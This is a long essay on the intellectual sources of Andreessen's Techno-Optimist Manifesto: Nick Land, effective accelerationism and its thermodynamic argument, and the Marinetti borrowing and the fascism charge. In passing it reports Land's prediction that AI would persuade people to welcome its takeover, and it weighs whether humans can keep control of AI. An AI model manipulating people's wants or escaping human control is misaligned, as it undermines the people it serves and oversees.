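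The critic Benjamin Noys named accelerationism in 2008 and meant the name as criticism, according to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a repost of a *New Yorker* profile of Land. Roger Zelazny had already used the word in his science fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967), whose "Accelerationists" want to share advanced technology with ordinary people, an aim closer to Andreessen's meaning than anything in Land's work.

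Left-wing writers took up the word first. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", which proposed to speed up technology while getting rid of capitalism. e-flux's *Escape Velocities* gives their reasoning, which is that capitalism has stopped delivering the wild change Land promised and now offers slightly better gadgets at best. The complaint fits the slow productivity growth after 2007, but the AI of the 2020s is much more than a slightly better gadget.

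Land dismisses left-accelerationism altogether. He argues that anything that can keep accelerating society is by nature capital, so acceleration without capital is impossible. This makes his claim true by definition. The American defence agency that paid for the early internet was not seeking a profit, and calling it "capital" because the internet sped things up doesn't tell us whether markets or governments are better at accelerating society.

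Neo-Nazis later adopted the word "accelerationism" for the idea of using terrorism to bring on social collapse. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used it in this sense in his manifesto. The term "effective accelerationism" appeared in 2022. These groups have very little in common besides the word. Andreessen, for example, wants the society around the technology to flourish.

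### Forever, pro-human and at our service

Andreessen and Land both describe technology and markets as reinforcing each other. Both also regard the market as a kind of intelligence that no planner can match, and want it to run faster. But Andreessen could have found nearly all of this in Hayek. Land adds the idea that the process outgrows the people who started it, which Andreessen contradicts in three claims.

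The first is that the machine "never ends" and spirals upward continuously, whereas Land's loop speeds up towards a breaking point. An economy that doubles every 20 years can in principle go on doubling for ever. If each doubling takes half as long as the last (20 years, then 10, then 5), infinitely many doublings would have to fit within 40 years, so the pattern must break down before then. Andreessen wants the spiral to last for ever, but he also cites Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, which is nearer to the accelerating pattern. The two would be compatible if the growth rate rose and then levelled off, but he doesn't discuss this.

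Andreessen says the techno-capital machine is "not anti-human" and may be "the most pro-human thing there is". By contrast, Land says of capital in "Meltdown" that "Man is something for it to overcome: a problem, drag."

Andreessen writes that the machine "works for us", and later that we will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Land uses the same word, "master", to say the opposite in his sentence about the temporary host.

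### Did Andreessen misread Land?

Within two weeks of the manifesto's appearance, the journalist Max Read wrote that Andreessen "gets Land exactly backwards", because for Land techno-capital "is our boss, not the other way around". In the same passage, reproduced by the blog Observational Epidemiology (2023), he mocked the phrase "the techno-capital machine" and asked whether Andreessen had bothered to read the work he was citing. Ganz (2023), in *Reading, Watching 10.29.23*, summarised Read's larger argument that the whole manifesto was a product of decline in the venture capital business.

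Others have said much the same. Acid Horizon's podcast episode *Effective Accelerationism*, subtitled "Nick Land for Tech Bros", faults the manifesto for showing a lack of understanding of its influences. The episode's guest, writing as Xenogothic, called e/acc "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism" in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023). In *The no-human future* (QOSHE, 2026), an essay copied from the magazine *Aeon*, the philosopher Vincent Lê distinguishes Land's darker vision from the accelerationism of both terrorists and technology investors.

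Read is right about the doctrine and has a smaller point about the wording. In "Machinic Desire" and "Meltdown", Land writes "technocapital", as one word, and "technocapital singularity". Neither essay contains the phrase "techno-capital machine", and the 2017 introduction doesn't use "techno-capital" at all. Land may have used the full phrase somewhere in three decades of books, blog posts and tweets. Even if he never did, it is a fair paraphrase, because he calls capital "machinic" and describes a "machine runaway". The problem is the word "termed", which implies that the phrase is Land's own.

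The suggestion that Andreessen hadn't read Land is much weaker. Very few defenders of free markets feel the need to say that the economy is "not anti-human". Land is the obvious person to have called it anti-human, and Andreessen names him earlier in the same part of the manifesto, so he is probably disagreeing with Land on purpose. If so, he should have said so, because a reader who had never heard of Land would think that Land also believed in an "engine of perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance".

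### Can Andreessen keep the loop and reject the ending?

People often borrow parts of theories, and Land can hardly object if Andreessen uses Land's account of capitalism and ignores his hopes for it. Land did the same with Deleuze and Guattari. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, he answered "Totally" when Lê sympathised with his indifference to what the two had wanted and added that being "for" the process is not really the point.

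The phrase "temporary host, not its master" is a prediction about who will be in control, so Andreessen has to show that it is wrong and can't set it aside as a matter of taste.

Andreessen's best evidence is the historical record. Over two centuries of this loop, people have become far richer and lived far longer, and buyers have received most of the value of new inventions. Land could accept every figure and still hold that people are only the loop's temporary host. Both views predict that life improves for as long as firms need people to do the work, and their predictions differ only after that, so the historical record can't settle the dispute.

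Andreessen needs two further arguments, one of them about what people want. "It serves us" presumably means that the machine gives people what they want, and Andreessen relies on Milton Friedman's remark that human wants are infinite. Land agrees that wants keep growing but explains this differently. In "Machinic Desire" he compares capital to a virus that spreads by addiction and reprograms its hosts' desires. If the machine produces the wants it satisfies, satisfying them is poor evidence that it serves anyone. Land still holds this view. When the musician Grimes asked him in San Francisco in 2026 whether AI would simply eat the universe, he predicted, according to the *New Yorker* profile, that AI would persuade her to find this more beautiful.

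In 1958 John Kenneth Galbraith made a tamer version of the argument about advertising, and Hayek answered it. Hayek said that, apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn nearly all their wants from those around them. Nobody is born wanting a particular novel, but that doesn't make the novel worthless. This is a good reply for most of what people buy, but it works less well for a gambling app whose designers test every screen to keep customers playing. Andreessen draws on Hayek elsewhere, but he doesn't use this reply or offer another.

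Andreessen also needs an argument about power. Firms now have to please people because people are their customers and workers. The manifesto makes a similar point about market discipline when it says that a seller whose buyers don't show up either changes or goes out of business. But that discipline depends on buyers having money. If machines push wages down as far as they could push the cook's, most people can punish a bad seller only if they have other income, from shares in the machines or from the state. Whether the machine worked for us would then depend on property law and taxes. He writes that markets can pay for a welfare system, but he also says that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals".

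A nuclear reactor shows that a process that feeds itself can be useful when somebody controls it. Each fission in the fuel sets off others. If every 100 fissions led to 101 more, the reaction would be about 21,000 times stronger after 1,000 rounds. Operators hold the ratio at 100 to 100 by moving control rods, which absorb some of the particles that carry the reaction on. Reactors can power cities because of this control. This counts against Land, who tends to write as if nobody could control such a process. Andreessen proposes to put intelligence and energy in a positive feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity", but he offers very little outside the market that could control the loop.

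Andreessen comes closest to an argument about control when he describes what AI is. According to a16z's summary of the podcast *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), he explains that AI is "best understood as code". People write code, so presumably they can rewrite it. Land told Compact that nobody knows what is going on inside a large language model, and that "You train it, rather than being able to program it." Land is mostly right about how engineers make these systems. They write the training program, and training sets the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Control may still be possible, but Andreessen would need more than the description of AI as code to show it.

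Another point in Andreessen's favor is that he calls for "conscious and deliberate propulsion" and fears that people will slow technology down, which makes sense only if human decisions still matter. Land has trouble explaining why they shouldn't matter, since so much of his later writing complains about people who get in the way. But if people can speed technology up or slow it down, they can probably direct it too, and Andreessen says almost nothing in the manifesto about which direction they should choose.

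The defence is possible, but the manifesto makes only part of it. Andreessen gives good reasons to think that the machine has worked for most people so far, but he asserts without argument that it always will.

### The Dark Enlightenment

Land's politics make him an awkward person to honour. In 2012 he published an online essay, "The Dark Enlightenment", which gave the neoreactionary movement a philosophical basis. It built on the writings of Curtis Yarvin, a software developer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug and wants to turn states into businesses. According to the *New Yorker* profile, Land argues that democracy keeps moving resources from productive people to unproductive ones until it ruins itself, and he came to favour authoritarian city-states ruled by computers.

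This looks like a sharp turn for someone who in his Warwick years had called for the overthrow of patriarchy and, in his earliest work, for "feminist violence". Compact's profile argues that he changed less than he seems to have. In the 1990s he wanted to free runaway capitalism from the "human security system". By 2013 he had decided that progressives were holding it back through the universities, the media and the civil service, which he and Yarvin called "the Cathedral". This argument has some merit, but it doesn't account for his views on race, which his theory of the loop doesn't require. d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, reports that Land calls himself a believer in "race realism", holds that ethnic groups differ in their average traits, and rejects the post-war ethical order on that basis. The art magazine Spike accuses him of "rampant antisemitism".

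None of this is in the manifesto. Andreessen names authoritarianism among his enemies and calls technology "universalist", meaning that a person's race or ethnicity makes no difference to it. Citing someone's account of capitalism also doesn't commit anyone to that person's other beliefs. Still, "The Dark Enlightenment" had been online for eleven years when Andreessen put Land on a list of saints, and he has called Land his "favorite philosopher", according to the *New Yorker* profile. His firm has been relaxed about the association. In October 2025 a16z released a podcast episode, Dell, Boyle and colleagues' *Monitoring the Situation #3* (2025), subtitled "Who Is Nick Land?". The blurb introduces him as "Silicon Valley's favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher".

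### What Land says about his admirers

When Compact asked Land in 2025 how much influence he had in the technology industry, he said he had "no idea" and wasn't in regular contact with anyone there. He also thought the question was backwards, because on his theory the ideas come from the future and he only passed them on. He said Donald Trump's return to office was not the future he had expected, and he couldn't claim that it proved him right.

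That October, *The Spectator* published Sobchak's interview *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, which opens with Andreessen and his list of saints. Sobchak asked Land about Elon Musk, immigration, demons and what accelerationism can teach us about the present. Land mentioned neither Andreessen nor e/acc in his answers, but one of them bears directly on the manifesto: "The acceleration isn't progress. It's a kind of entropy with speed attached." He was talking about politics and culture as well as technology, and about institutions that are falling apart faster than anyone can follow.

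Sobchak also asked Land whether he was optimistic or pessimistic, and he said that neither category applied. Land would therefore not accept Read's description of his accelerationism as "constitutionally pessimistic", though it may seem fair from a human point of view.

Land was much warmer in San Francisco a few months later. The founder of an AI hedge fund had flown him in, and about a hundred people, many of them young and some from the leading AI companies, came to hear him at a party in a mansion. He told them that everyone he met seemed to be "doing amazing things". He was particularly taken with a data officer at the hedge fund who was working to replace himself with AI. Andreessen might well admire the data officer too, but would expect him to find a better job once AI had replaced him.

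## Beff Jezos, bayeslord and effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism started in 2022 as a half-joking slogan among a few friends on Twitter, who then gave it a theory drawn from thermodynamics. Andreessen names two of them, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, as patron saints. He shares their enthusiasm for growth and some of their vocabulary, but he leaves out the physics and promises people a much safer place in the future than they do.

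### Who started it

Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded a chip company, Extropic. Forbes identified him in December 2023, after a forensic laboratory matched recordings of Jezos's voice to Verdon's. He then gave a long interview under his own name on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). His co-author still uses the pseudonym bayeslord.

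The group met in Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms, where they talked to perhaps 20 people at three or four in the morning. Verdon recalled that they bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety researchers, and that a friend called Zesty came up with the name. These memories come from diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a volunteer's rough transcript of a conversation with Andreessen early that year. When Verdon announced the movement in May 2022, several people replied asking what "e/acc" was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

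bayeslord had a more serious motive. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", about what a civilisation would need to do if some future invention made mass destruction easy. bayeslord remembered him as recommending a world government with total surveillance, and feared that effective altruists were gaining enough money and influence to bring one about. Bostrom did discuss both measures, but as what safety might require if such an invention were on its way. He didn't campaign for them.

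The founders' early statements may not fully reflect their views. bayeslord told Andreessen that they had kept their views vague at first, which left critics less to attack. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview released in July 2026, Verdon called Jezos an "instrumental character" who took the extreme opposite position to the AI safety camp to pull opinion towards the middle.

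### From heat to capitalism

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published their fullest account of the doctrine, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, that July. It depends on the idea of free energy, which is energy that can still do something useful. Petrol in a tank can move a car. After the drive the same amount of energy still exists, as slightly warmer air and road, but nobody can drive anywhere with it. Physicists say that its entropy has risen, meaning roughly that the energy has spread out. The argument then goes like this:

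1. Matter that captures free energy can maintain and copy itself, so physics favours it. The authors take this from Jeremy England, an American physicist who studies the origin of life and calls the process "dissipative adaptation".
2. Evolution is a special case. So is intelligence, because a creature that notices patterns finds more food.
3. Companies and states compete for resources in the same way. Capitalism moves resources to the most useful of them, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, a view the authors share with Land.
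4. Such a system adapts fastest when it contains a lot of variety. Regulators reduce the variety, and they understand the system too poorly to steer it.
5. People should therefore help the process along and carry intelligence to the stars.

The fourth step uses the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose all the firms in two countries start at the same size. In the first country, half the firms grow by 10 percent a year and the other half don't grow, while in the second, every firm grows by 5 percent. Both economies grow by 5 percent at first. After ten years, the first country's fast firms are 2.6 times their original size and make up 72 percent of its economy, which now grows by 7.2 percent a year, while the second country's economy still grows by 5 percent.

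This is a good reason to let firms try different things, as long as a firm that fails ruins only itself. Suppose instead that each of 100 laboratories has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that kills everybody, leaving no one to learn from the mistake. The chance of getting through one year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and adding more laboratories lowers it.

Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts Manifold, put a version of this to Verdon. He said the worriers would welcome as much variety as possible if they could reduce the risk of the very worst outcomes. Verdon replied that nobody can do that without also losing the great breakthroughs, because those are extreme events too. Air safety suggests that people sometimes can, since flying has become both far safer and far more common since the 1960s. But Verdon could fairly point out that airliners are no faster than they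 were then.

### Does physics favour intelligence?

The first step claims more than physicists have shown. The authors derive it from results known as fluctuation theorems, which compare a process with the same process running backwards:

probability of a process ÷ probability of its reverse = e^(ΔS/k)

ΔS is the entropy that the process produces, and k is a constant. If ΔS is 10k, the process is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. This is why broken eggs don't reassemble themselves. But the formula doesn't compare one process with another, so it doesn't follow that the future with the most energy use is the most likely. A log would produce a lot of entropy by burning, but it can lie in a shed for a century if nothing ignites it. England's equations include how easily matter can get from one arrangement to another. Jezos and bayeslord leave this out when they write that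 the universe "exponentially favors" matter that captures more energy.

A bias towards using energy would also not be a bias towards minds. A forest fire uses up free energy much faster than the forest does. If the test is lasting a long time, cyanobacteria have survived for more than two billion years without brains. Intelligence has plainly helped humans capture a great deal of energy, but humans are only one species and have done this only very recently.

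### From fact to duty

Even if the physics were right, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* would still need to explain why anyone should help the universe along. It says that e/acc follows the "will of the universe", but David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that a description of how things are can't establish, by itself, what people ought to do. The argument needs an extra premise, that we should promote whatever the universe tends towards, which is very hard to believe. A reader commenting under the piece imagined a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. On the usual reading of the second law of thermodynamics, the universe is also heading for a cold, uniform state in which nothing can live, and accelerationists don't want to hurry that along.

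They can reply that they meant only the spread of life and intelligence, not everything that happens. That is a respectable thing to value, but their conclusion then rests on that value, and thermodynamics can only help us estimate how likely we are to get what we want. Someone could accept all of Verdon's physics and still prefer a slower and safer route.

Verdon has a better argument, summed up as "accelerate or die". Groups that stop adapting lose out to groups that keep adapting, so anyone who wants to last has to keep up. This argument depends on a wish to survive rather than on any will of the universe, and history offers some support, since nineteenth-century China suffered badly for falling behind industrial Europe. This is a reason for a country to keep up with its rivals, but it doesn't follow that they should all go as fast as possible, because they might all be better off agreeing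 to slow down. Verdon told Manifold that America and China would secretly break any such agreement, and Hsu argued that enforcing one would take a world government. They may be right, but these are political judgments that can't be derived from physics.

He is also inconsistent about whether progress needs his help. In the same interview he said "You don't actually have the power to stop progress", and later that without a movement like his "we would have pretty bad outcomes". The most charitable reading is that opponents can't stop technology everywhere but can do a lot of damage where they live. In that case a slower path is available, at least for a while, and he needs to show that it is worse.

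His measure of progress is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version,

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10

where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts and scores 0.73. A civilisation that captured all the sun's output would score about 2.06. We could also raise our score by leaving the lights on, and nobody's happiness affects it at all. That doesn't bother Verdon, who says that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics and that pleasure and pain are only rough signals of whether a creature will survive. He objects that people who set out to maximise pleasure would end up on drugs in virtual reality. This is a fair point against caring about nothing except pleasure. It works just as well against caring about nothing except watts, since most people want friends, freedom and healthy children more than either.

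### Humans and their successors

Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it doesn't matter to them whether minds run on neurons or something else. Jezos calls himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence will have to become non-biological to reach the stars. He and bayeslord attribute this view to "parts of e/acc", and many people who use the label simply like new technology and expect it to make life longer and better.

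Jezos and bayeslord compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth. The comparison is poor because no observation could refute a parent's wish for human grandchildren the way astronomers' observations refuted that belief.

They also dismiss the worry that clever machines that feel nothing might dominate the future, because they think conscious minds would outcompete them. They give no evidence for this, and chess programs, which few people believe to be conscious, have been beating the best human players for about twenty years.

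These views do not amount to wanting people gone. Verdon now hopes for a "symbiotic outcome" and expects enhanced humans, human–machine hybrids and purely artificial minds to exist side by side. But he told Manifold that people who stay as they are will "progressively become low fitness and die out", and he described himself as at peace with every path.

### How much of this is in the manifesto?

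| | Jezos and bayeslord | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|
| Case for growth | Life and intelligence spread by capturing energy | Growth makes people better off, and only technology can sustain it |
| Physics | The foundation of the whole argument | No thermodynamics; energy matters because it improves lives |
| Humans | One form of intelligence among many possible ones | "All the machines work for us" |
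| Regulation | Suppresses variety and can't steer a complex system | Hostile to central planning and precaution, with little on specific rules |
| AI risk | A fear spread by "AGI alarmists" | A slogan in a campaign against technology |

The agreement on markets is close. Andreessen also calls the market "a form of intelligence" and says he believes in competition because he believes in evolution. He also says he believes in "embracing variance", an odd phrase for an economic essay. In the 2023 conversation, Verdon had urged Andreessen and the other listeners to "embrace the variance" and had repeatedly used the phrase "the techno-capital machine". Andreessen credits the latter phrase to Land, but he may well have picked it up from Verdon's circle.

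The manifesto sounds most like e/acc when it discusses energy. If everyone used a thousand times as much energy as an American does now, humanity's Kardashev score would rise to about 1.09. But Andreessen wants more energy because it allows more people and better lives. He expects our descendants to live in the stars, while Verdon would be content to send machines there.

As long as growth is good for people, the two doctrines recommend the same things. They would conflict if machines ever became better at capturing energy without us. That future would be a disaster by Andreessen's standards, because he defends the machine on the grounds that it serves us, but it could be a success by the standards of the 2022 *Notes*.

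### Is Andreessen an effective accelerationist?

About seven months before the manifesto, Andreessen said in a conversation transcribed on diyhpl.us, "I'm not sure if I'm a full effective accelerationist, you tell me," adding that he was an "un-ironic accelerationist". He said that stagnation had been society's main problem since the 1970s, that slow growth turns politics into a fight over who gets what, and that people should therefore push technology forward as hard as possible. Verdon told him he had "nailed it" when he asked whether that was e/acc.

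Andreessen had not mentioned thermodynamics or the future of the human species. If we go by Verdon's answer, anyone who wants much faster growth through technology counts as an effective accelerationist. Andreessen accepted the label in this loose sense. He put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile in 2023, as did Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator. By July of that year, Business Insider was reporting that Andreessen had embraced the movement.

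Andreessen also knew the stricter, thermodynamic version. He discussed effective accelerationism and "Thermodynamics, Life, and Human Progress" for about twelve minutes on the Hermitix podcast, according to the episode's chapter list. He and Ellis reissued the interview through a16z in August 2025. The original probably dates from the summer of 2023, since another chapter is about superconductors, and a Korean team's claim to have made a room-temperature superconductor was in the news in August 2023. If so, Andreessen could explain the thermodynamic argument shortly before he wrote the manifesto, but he left it out of the text.

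His reasons are unknown. He may have thought the physics would put off general readers, or he may never have been convinced by it. He knew that people could draw a darker conclusion from the same premises, because in the 2023 conversation he summarised Land's view as being that the machine has its own goals and has enslaved mankind.

Journalists immediately linked the manifesto to the movement. *Fortune* put "effective accelerationism" in the web address of Meyer's article the day after the manifesto came out, and the *Financial Times* and the German *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also treated the text as an expression of the movement's views. They were right that Andreessen sympathized with the movement, but the 2022 *Notes* alone would give a reader a false idea of the manifesto.

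The manifesto must have introduced many people to e/acc, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other events that autumn. *The Information* had published a long article on the movement nine days earlier. The crisis at OpenAI followed in November. In December the Forbes article appeared, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, publicly warned against the movement's attitude to AI. When Verdon told the story to Manifold, he said Andreessen, Tan and "many, many players in tech" had come to regard e/acc as their camp. He named Andreessen first but didn't mention the manifesto.

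### Verdon in 2026

Verdon has kept the physics and now wants to publish it in peer-reviewed papers, with help from researchers associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Friston's theory describes living things as systems that survive by predicting their surroundings. Verdon also uses Land's idea of hyperstition to argue that people who dwell on AI disaster make it more likely. He is partly right, since fear of AI did lead some people to found AI companies. But people who worried about plane crashes made planes safer, so worrying about a disaster doesn't generally cause it.

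He told Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation and now thinks some balance is necessary. He reasons that because little information about a complex society reaches the people at the top, they should give only a few simple instructions. His model is the Federal Reserve, which sets an interest rate and leaves businesses to work out the rest. He can imagine some AI regulation along those lines, but for now he thinks no regulation is best.

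He also fears that one company or government will get far ahead of everyone else in AI and use it to dominate them, as do many of the people he calls "doomers". His remedies are open-source models and a right to own computing power, modelled on the American right to bear arms. As evidence he pointed to Anthropic, which had just lost control of its most advanced models after the American government intervened. He said the problem wouldn't have come up if OpenAI and xAI had had models as strong. That seems optimistic, because the government could have ordered all three companies to withdraw their models.

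## The list of patron saints, Marinetti and the charge of fascism

Andreessen lists 56 "patron saints" at the end of the manifesto, including Nick Land, Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, an Italian poet who helped to found the fascist movement. Several critics have taken Marinetti's presence as a sign of fascist sympathies. Whether that charge is fair depends partly on who the other saints are and what Andreessen commits himself to by naming them.

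### Who is on the list

Andreessen gives only names, with no dates, book titles or explanations. There are 52 real people under their own names, three Twitter accounts, and John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* (1957). Several people would fit more than one group, but a rough sorting looks like this:

| Group | Entries | Examples | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 17 | Adam Smith, David Ricardo, Friedrich Hayek, Paul Romer | The case for markets, trade and innovation |
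| Historians and popular writers on growth | 11 | Joel Mokyr, Matt Ridley, Calestous Juma | Why growth began, and why people resist new technology |
| Scientists and technologists | 8 | Ada Lovelace, John von Neumann, Ray Kurzweil | Computing, and forecasts of where it leads |
| Philosophers and political thinkers | 6 | Friedrich Nietzsche, Bertrand Russell, James Burnham | Ideas about ambition, elites and acceleration |
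| Other writers, editors and artists | 10 | Isabel Paterson, Stewart Brand, Andy Warhol | Libertarian politics and enthusiasm for machines |
| Twitter accounts | 3 | @PessimistsArc | Online accelerationism, and old scares about inventions |
| Fictional characters | 1 | John Galt | The inventor as hero |

Half of those listed are economists or write about growth, and they supply most of the manifesto's argument. Some of its mood comes from the magazine *Wired*, which Louis Rossetto co-founded and Kevin Kelly helped to edit. According to Karpf, Rossetto insisted in the 1990s that the media and the government were clinging to power by frightening people about the internet, and in 2018 he was still calling for "militant optimism". Andreessen makes much the same claim when he describes a "demoralization campaign" against technology.

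Galt is an odd hero for an accelerationist who thinks that slowing AI down is "a form of murder". In the novel he invents a motor that could give the world almost free energy, abandons it, and persuades other inventors and industrialists to stop work until society collapses. Andreessen presumably admires his contempt for officials who live off other people's work.

### What Andreessen commits himself to

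Andreessen offers the list in place of citations and tells readers to "read the work of these people, and you too will become a Techno-Optimist". He doesn't say they agree with him or with one another. He names 19 of them in the manifesto's body, usually for a particular idea, and quotes Marinetti there without naming him. The other 36 appear only in the list, so readers have to guess what he learned from them.

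Several of the 56 patron saints on the list disagree with Andreessen about a great deal. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, overlooked this in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto*, where he sarcastically admired Andreessen's ability to cite "56 of his allies and nobody who disagrees".

Andreessen borrows the phrase "slouching toward Utopia" from the title of Brad DeLong's 2022 history of the modern economy and takes it to mean "doing the best fallen humanity can do". DeLong is a Berkeley economist who worked at the Treasury under President Clinton, according to ProMarket's *Brad DeLong*. He is as impressed by technology as Andreessen is, but he meant "slouching" as a complaint. He thinks people learned to produce enough for everybody and then failed to share it fairly or use it well. In slides that VoxEU (2022) published, he says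 that in rich countries neoliberalism, roughly the programme of freer markets and smaller government since about 1980, kept only its promise "to make the rich richer".

The same slides present DeLong as building on Karl Polanyi, as the historian Charles Kindleberger built on Hyman Minsky's theory of financial crises. Polanyi argued that people will never let markets alone decide what happens to their work and homes, and will demand protection. Andreessen says little about such demands except that bad ideas cause them.

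Paul Romer shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics for explaining how ideas drive growth. His best-known model supports Noah Smith's point that markets alone produce too little research. In a 2018 essay he distinguished "complacent optimism", the feeling of a child waiting for presents, from "conditional optimism", the feeling of a child who wants a treehouse and sees that it will take wood, nails and some friends. He thought his theory supported only the conditional kind. Andreessen sounds like a conditional optimist when he quotes the physicist David Deutsch on our responsibility for the future, but his upward spiral that "continues forever" is closer to complacent optimism. In 2019 Romer proposed a tax on targeted digital advertising, the main business of Meta, where Andreessen is a director.

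Bertrand Russell's place on the list is harder to explain. In *Icarus* (1924) he feared that science would strengthen whoever was already in power instead of making people happy. He also wanted to pay everyone a small income whether or not they worked, a policy that Andreessen says would turn people into "zoo animals". In 1955 he and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto warning that nuclear war might end the human race. Horowitz and Andreessen agreed on their podcast that brilliant scientists are poor guides to politics, and Horowitz recommended a book on the subject, *When Reason Goes on Holiday*, by another of the saints, the philosopher Neven Sesardić. Russell's campaign against the bomb is close to what they were criticizing.

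James Burnham, a former Trotskyist who became a conservative, argued in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that capitalism was dying and that managers would replace owners as the ruling class. Andreessen's hostility to credentialed experts fits Burnham's later politics, but his faith that capitalism will last forever conflicts with the book's argument. In *The Machiavellians* (1943), Burnham advised readers to look past a political writer's professed noble aims and ask whose interests he serves. A reader who applies that advice to the manifesto will start with Andreessen's investments in technology companies.

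Even the free-market thinkers fit the list less neatly than they seem to. The political scientist Farrell (2023) points out in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* that Hayek fiercely criticized what he called the "religion of the engineers". Andreessen can reply that, like Hayek, he opposes planning, and that Hayek's targets were followers of the French thinker Saint-Simon, who wanted experts to plan society.

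Andreessen's views are harder to reconcile with Thomas Sowell's. Andreessen says he shares Sowell's "Constrained Vision", in which human nature doesn't change much and every gain involves a trade-off. But he also believes that more technology can solve any material problem. City Journal's *Was Nietzsche a Techno-Optimist*, an essay by a writer who shares the constrained vision, calls the two positions "directly at odds" and gives contraception as an example. The pill gave women control over their fertility but also helped cause the low birth rates that Andreessen deplores.

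People often learn from writers they mostly disagree with, so none of this makes the list dishonest. But it does mean that a name on the list, including Marinetti's, is weak evidence of what Andreessen believes.

### Marinetti's two manifestos

Marinetti launched Futurism with a manifesto that the Paris newspaper *Le Figaro* printed on 20 February 1909. The artistic movement celebrated speed, machines, youth and violence. In the manifesto, he called a racing car more beautiful than the *Victory of Samothrace*, the ancient Greek statue in the Louvre. He also glorified war as "the world's only hygiene", expressed contempt for women, and called for the destruction of museums and libraries.

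His seventh point, in the English text of Marinetti's *Manifesto Futurista* that a New York college posted in 2018, is that "Beauty exists only in struggle" and that every masterpiece has something aggressive about it. Then comes the sentence that Andreessen altered:

- Marinetti: "Poetry must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown"
- Andreessen: "Technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown"

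Andreessen's sentence and Marinetti's both end "to force them to bow before man". Andreessen calls this a paraphrase, but he has copied the whole numbered point from an existing translation and changed one word. Other translators chose different wording. For example, the version on a University of Pittsburgh site, *The Founding and Manifesto of Futurism*, has "a violent attack on unknown forces".

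Andreessen attributes the lines only to "a manifesto of a different time and place". Marinetti's name appears much further down, among the saints, so a reader who doesn't recognise the lines can't connect them to him. Global Nerdy (2023), a technology blog, identified the source within two days. The blogger knew Futurism through Art of Noise, a 1980s pop group named after a Futurist essay on music.

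Ten years after the Futurist manifesto, Marinetti helped found the organisation that became Mussolini's Fascist party, and his own small Futurist party merged into it. He and Alceste de Ambris, a trade unionist and nationalist, wrote its programme, the Fascist Manifesto of 1919, which demanded votes for women, an eight-hour day, a minimum wage and a heavy tax on capital. Andreessen would object to much of this programme, most of which Mussolini soon abandoned.

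Marinetti's later conduct is therefore better evidence of his politics than his co-authorship is. He left the movement in 1920, when he thought Mussolini was growing too friendly with the monarchy and the Church, but he later returned. He accepted a seat in the regime's Royal Academy and was still loyal when he died in December 1944, in the part of Italy that fascists still governed. A commenter under *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* describes him as a supporter who cared more about national revival than about racial hatred. That seems roughly right, but it is a weak defence of him.

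### Does the borrowing show fascist sympathy?

Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a 'Saint' in Unhinged Manifesto* makes the charge most plainly. It argues that plenty of other artists and thinkers belonged to the Futurist movement, so calling Marinetti in particular a saint "is a choice". Third Bit's *Technofascism* (2026) repeats the charge and adds that the citation was "presumably not accidental". In *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist*, a podcast from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, a host moves from the anti-democratic blogger Curtis Yarvin's influence on JD Vance to the manifesto's passage on techno-capital.

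These critics are right that Andreessen chose Marinetti deliberately, because he could not have copied a Futurist slogan by accident. But people choose sources for many reasons, and citing Marinetti no more shows that Andreessen is a fascist than citing Russell shows that he is a socialist.

A critic can reply that the two cases differ. Andreessen doesn't quote Russell, but he borrows Marinetti's celebration of struggle and violence, the part of Futurism that led most directly to fascism. He also lists "aggression" among his values, and soon after the borrowed lines he writes, "We are not victims, we are conquerors." This is a serious point, and it makes what Andreessen borrowed matter more than the presence of Marinetti's name on the list.

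In the borrowed lines people assault "the forces of the unknown", and in the sentences that follow they overcome nature and put lightning to work. Andreessen never suggests attacking other people, whereas Marinetti wanted war. Andreessen hopes technology will redirect the urge to fight, and writes that the drive "to gain territory" "can be channeled productively into building technology". He thinks the best moral argument for markets is that they give peaceful work to people who might otherwise "raise armies and start religions". The philosopher William James proposed something similar in 1910, when he looked for a "moral equivalent of war".

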